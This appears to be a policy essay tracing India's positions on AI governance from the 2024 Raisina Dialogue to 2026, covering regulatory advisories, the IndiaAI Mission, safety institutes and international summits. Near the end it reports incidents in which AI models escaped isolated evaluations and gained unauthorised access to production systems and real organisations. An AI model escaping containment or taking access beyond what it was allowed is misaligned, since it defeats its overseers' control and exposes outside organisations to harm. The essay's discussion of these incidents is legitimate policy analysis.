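There is still a reasonable case for a forum of partners. Relations between India and China had been tense since the border clashes of 2020, and countries that want to coordinate supply chains or share intelligence need to know that they agree on the threat. Jaishankar made a related argument on 23 February, warning that China would play "mind games" by presenting its relationship with India as a matter for the two countries alone, and saying that India should use other countries to get better terms. DRDO's press digest also carries his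 remarks.

Candour is a weaker reason for having no Chinese panellists than it may seem. Chinese officials could watch the public sessions on the live streams, though they could not reply. Confidential talk belonged in the private meetings around the conference, such as those Chauhan held with foreign defence chiefs, and a few Chinese panellists would not have interfered with those. Without them, the audience missed an argument it needed to hear, especially about AI.

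A smaller group of partners met on 24 February for the first Raisina Quad Think Tank Forum. The Quad consists of India, the United States, Japan and Australia. StratNews Global reports that the forum was held a day after the Dialogue closed, in an auditorium about 1.5 km away. Critical technology was one of several subjects discussed. Lokmat Times' *EAM Jaishankar affirms Quad's rise as "significant, substantive platform" for Indo-Pacific democracies* reports that Jaishankar spoke about supply chains for telecoms, cyber security, semiconductors and AI. He also mentioned the Quad's work in Palau on Open RAN, which lets a mobile network operator combine equipment from different manufacturers.

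Open RAN is attractive to the Quad partly because it offers an alternative to buying a whole network from a Chinese company such as Huawei. But Jaishankar did not mention China once in his speech, as Balachandran notes in *QUAD offers a developmental-cum security model for democracies in the Indo-Pacific region*. NESA Center's *2nd San Diego Process* (2024) describes a later meeting more clearly devoted to technology, the Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Forum of August 2024, which ORF helped to organise.

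## What happened to these positions after 2024

### The March 2024 advisories and the IndiaAI Mission

On 1 March 2024, a week after the Raisina Dialogue closed, MeitY departed sharply from the light regulation of AI developers that its ministers had been defending. It sent online platforms an advisory requiring them to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested (LatestLY, *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*). Every large language model makes mistakes, and MeitY set no test of reliability, so the requirement could have covered almost all of them. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) reports that platforms also had to guard against bias.

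The advisory's legal force was doubtful. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding rules in India, though they show how the government is thinking. IAPP also treats this advisory as a follow-up to a 26 December 2023 advisory on deepfakes, which would place its origins before the conference. Start-up founders objected anyway. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to the Indian media-law site IPRMENTLAW. On 15 March MeitY issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement but still asked companies to label unreliable models.

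Nachiappan takes the reversal as evidence of a nimble government, but Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, describe one that had wavered since 2022 because of internal disagreement. One official suggested to them that the March advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. Another, who helped to frame AI policy, complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. All seventeen of their interviewees were anonymous, so nobody can check these remarks, but internal disagreement explains a two-week reversal better than agility does. In either case, the government had dropped prior approval of models and returned to light rules for developers and binding ones for platforms.

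On 7 March, between the two advisories, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme that Chandrasekhar had described in January. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI Mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* (2024) lists "tech sovereignty" among the mission's aims. India's Press Information Bureau listed a "Safe & Trusted AI" component, but the mission centred on computing power, with more than 10,000 GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. In December 2025 the bureau put the budget at 103.7 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years and said that the mission had reached 38,000 GPUs.

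Access to computing power is the clearest case of an Indian position from early 2024 that grew stronger afterwards. Officials had said that poorer countries needed this access, and India then paid for some computing power. This gives India only limited sovereignty, because it imports the processors and some American companies run more of them in a single data centre than India has funded.

### GPAI and the argument over a safety institute

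GPAI's members met in New Delhi on 3 July 2024 and agreed to combine their work with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include India. The combined partnership kept GPAI's name, adopted the OECD's AI principles as its basis and had 44 members. India gained a seat in a larger body on equal terms with the OECD's members. But the new members all came from the OECD, so the merger did little to fulfil the December 2023 summit's promise to recruit low- and middle-income countries.

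At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the EU and ten countries agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers. India attended but was not one of the ten. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024), then director of Carnegie India, described the argument that followed in India.

Supporters thought an Indian institute could give the government technical skills it lacked, especially for testing AI systems. They also argued that if the network of institutes ended up setting world standards, India would be better off as a member, and its example might lead other Global South countries to join. Sceptics in industry and government expected the institute to become another regulator in a country that already had many, and some suspected that India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. People who had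 negotiated the GPAI declaration told Chaudhuri that access to computing power mattered at least as much as safety.

Chaudhuri's own proposal was a research hub, perhaps at a leading technical university, that would have no role in domestic regulation. Engineers from Kenya or Germany could work there on uses of AI in farming or health, with cheap computing power and open models. This addresses the fear of bureaucracy well, but it departs from the original purpose, because a hub that adapts open models for farmers may never examine whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon.

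In November 2024 Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement across government, industry and civil society that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for now. None of the industry representatives they interviewed wanted one. A senior MeitY official had said publicly that the government was looking at regulating AI's applications instead of the technology. This use-by-use approach was one of the options ORF's researchers had set out before the 2024 Dialogue. Google also favoured it, but Microsoft had called for laws on "highly capable AI foundation models", which would apply directly to developers.

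Some activists were more worried about the state. One told Mohanty and Sahu that the government's own use of AI needed immediate intervention, including a review of facial recognition in public services, because it was more likely to affect people's legal rights.

Mohanty and Sahu also listed thirteen AI risks, including loss of control and superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence), although in February they had called existential risk an "obsession" of the developed world. But they gave the government almost the same advice as before, which was to deal with individual issues such as deepfakes and leave the underlying technology alone.

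In January 2025 Vaishnaw announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute that would work through a network of universities and research bodies, fairly close to Chaudhuri's suggestion. The plan gave supporters the institute they wanted without creating a new regulator, which the sceptics did not want.

### The 2025 Dialogue and the governance guidelines

AI was much more prominent at the next Raisina Dialogue, held from 17 to 19 March 2025. ORF's *Conference Booklet* (2025) lists several sessions on it, with the organisers' questions for each. On the main stage, Vaishnaw was to discuss "Winning the AI Marathon: India in the Global AI Race" with Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, and Vinod Dham, an investor.

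The organisers had asked about a corporate "digital dystopia" a year earlier, but their questions for that session, where an OpenAI executive spoke, were about competition. ORF asked whether India could match richer countries' spending on computing power, whether emerging economies could get the most advanced chips, and how to build good models for a country with so many languages. It also asked whether DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had cost comparatively little, showed that China was catching up.

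Military AI, a side topic in 2024, also received more attention. For an invitation-only lunch session titled "Authoritarian AI: Understanding the Politburo of Innovation", ORF asked whether an arms race in autonomous weapons could lead to new forms of conflict. The speakers included the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, and an executive of G42, an Emirati AI company, but nobody from China, although the session was about Chinese AI. China had been completely absent in 2024. This time the booklet lists a Chinese academic, Xie Chao of Fudan University, but for a discussion of the BRICS group rather than AI.

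The older themes remained. Chandrasekhar, by then a former minister, was due to speak on "Virtual Rubicon: Governing Digital Frontiers", about online extremism, free speech and national control of digital networks. Digital public infrastructure (DPI) had its own conclave on 20 March, where the organisers asked for a consensus on "regulation and safeguards" for DPI, and how to balance AI's need for data with the right to privacy. ORF's 2024 questions had raised neither point.

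Frontier risk did not advance in the same way. ORF's questions for these AI and digital sessions did not cover testing models before release or losing control of them. The booklet is only a programme, so speakers could have raised either subject.

MeitY set out its policy in the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025. The guidelines proposed no separate AI law, relied on existing statutes and made "Innovation over Restraint" one of seven guiding principles. Ministers had tended to favour light regulation in February 2024, and the guidelines made it written policy. They also gave the safety institute a role in research and testing, but made no technical safety measures compulsory.

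### The AI Impact Summit and the 2026 Dialogue

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Vaishnaw described India's approach as large-scale diffusion of AI, economic viability and "techno-legal" governance, according to Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026). The term "techno-legal" comes from DPI. As Chaudhuri uses it, it means that engineers build a principle such as privacy into a system's code, so the state does not have to rely on a regulator to enforce it afterwards. The method suits a payment network that the government designs itself, but it is less obviously suited to a foreign company's model, whose code Indian officials do not write and may never see.

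India then hosted the five-day AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which ended on 20 February. The series had begun at Bletchley as the AI Safety Summit, and the change from "Safety" to "Impact" reflects the host's main priority. The host's own account, Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026), announced a "strong global endorsement" of India's vision of responsible AI.

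Frontier AI was still on the agenda in 2026. Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* lists a Delhi Declaration and frontier AI commitments among the subjects of Vaishnaw's closing briefing. It also lists new Indian regulations requiring transparency about AI-generated content. These regulations continue his earlier push for platform accountability, the position from early 2024 that had moved furthest into binding rules.

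The 2026 Raisina Dialogue opened on 5 March, two weeks after the summit. New Kerala (2026) reports that Jaishankar told the inaugural session the discussions would be about new capabilities and "above all technology, particularly artificial intelligence". Two years earlier it had been a lesser theme. The technology pillar, which the High Commission of India in Colombo lists as "Tomorrowland: Towards a Tech-topia", also had a more optimistic name than in 2024.

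The panel "Intelligence Bias: Equity, Inclusion and Growth in the Age of AI" took up the Global South argument in more practical terms than *Raisina Chronicles* had in 2024. Acton, who was in the audience, reports that Tshering Cigay Dorji, the former head of a technology park in Bhutan, asked how a very small country without its own AI infrastructure could benefit from the technology and not be bypassed. Bhutan has been developing a model to teach its national language, Dzongkha, but with tools that others built. Smriti Irani, the former Indian minister, was more hopeful and said AI had democratised the use of technology. Both can be right, since a farmer with a cheap phone can use an AI service her government has no say over.

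Two American panellists raised concerns closer to those of Bletchley. Rajesh Gupta, a dean at the University of California San Diego, said that people are used to having agency over machines, but "now we have situation where something else has the agency". He found it very unsettling that such a system might not follow the rules that bind humans. Meredith Walker, an economist, argued that a modern economy depends on pricing risk and knowing who should pay when things go wrong, and that the accountable party has to be a human. No written account of the 2024 technology sessions records similar remarks. Still, these were two remarks on a panel about inclusion, which Acton says ended "without a tidy resolution".

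### India at the United Nations

In January 2024 Chandrasekhar said that there must be a global framework for AI. Governments got a place to discuss one in July 2026, when the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva. Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's minister of state for external affairs, spoke there on 7 July. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he said that AI governance should preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse. He also insisted that the UN was the right place for the dialogue, which he called a "deciding forum".

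Singh said the Global South must close its "glaring capacity gaps" before it can take a meaningful part in governing AI, a condition Indian officials had been setting for years. The condition has a good practical reason, because a government without engineers or computing power cannot check what a developer tells it. But putting capacity first is risky, since closing those gaps could take a decade or more and frontier developers will not pause their work in the meantime.

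The difference between India's priorities and those of some European governments was clearer in September. Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) describes an initiative led by Finland and Norway for closer international cooperation on frontier AI, while world leaders were seeking common safety standards and ways to verify that developers meet them. On 22 September, Jaishankar cautioned that AI must not create new divides. He wanted governance to be "human-centric" and asked developing countries to use their existing platforms to press their concerns.

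The two agendas are compatible, and verification might help developing countries, which can rarely inspect a model themselves. But support for frontier oversight had grown quickly by then, while India's foreign minister was still arguing mainly about who is included.

### Adoption first or rules for the frontier

Indian commentators now disagree about whether that is enough. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) cites analysts who think India's more immediate concern is spreading AI and managing the consequences, because it is not yet pushing the frontier. Amitabh Kant, who represented India in G20 negotiations and once ran the government think tank NITI Aayog, argues in Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race* that India can become an AI power without building the biggest models. He thinks it can do this by using AI in healthcare,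 education, manufacturing and city planning, and by drawing on its green energy and its engineers.

This advice on spending is hard to fault, since a billion dollars does much more good in clinics and schools than in competing with American laboratories. It is a weaker argument for leaving frontier safety to others, because the more widely Indians use foreign models, the more they stand to lose when one fails.

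*BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (Mithun MK, 2026) argues that such failures have already begun. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated evaluation and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Yet the declaration from the BRICS leaders' meeting in New Delhi that September recognised the risks of AI without proposing any restraint on frontier development.

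Mithun MK wants India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary slowdown. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access to training systems and incident reports, and governments would agree on capability levels that would trigger more tests or a halt. He recognizes the risk that a pause could preserve the American and Chinese lead, so he would pair it with wider access to computing power and systems in local languages. This makes his plan more attractive to developing countries but harder to negotiate, because the leading states would have to share resources as well as slow down.

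*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) argues that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk may have self-serving reasons for backing a slowdown, but that dismissing the danger they warn about could be catastrophic. That seems right, because a rule can benefit a company and still be a good rule, and the break-ins happened regardless of the companies' motives.

Others want India to act for itself. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) argues that the country cannot be a bystander to superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) argues for legislation, which could protect Indians and set an example for other emerging economies.

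Indian law could not easily control how an American company trains a model, but it could set conditions for selling one in India, a very large market. MeitY tried a crude version of this in March 2024, which lasted two weeks. A law would have a better chance if it applied only to the most capable models, specified exactly which tests they must pass, and exempted ordinary start-ups.
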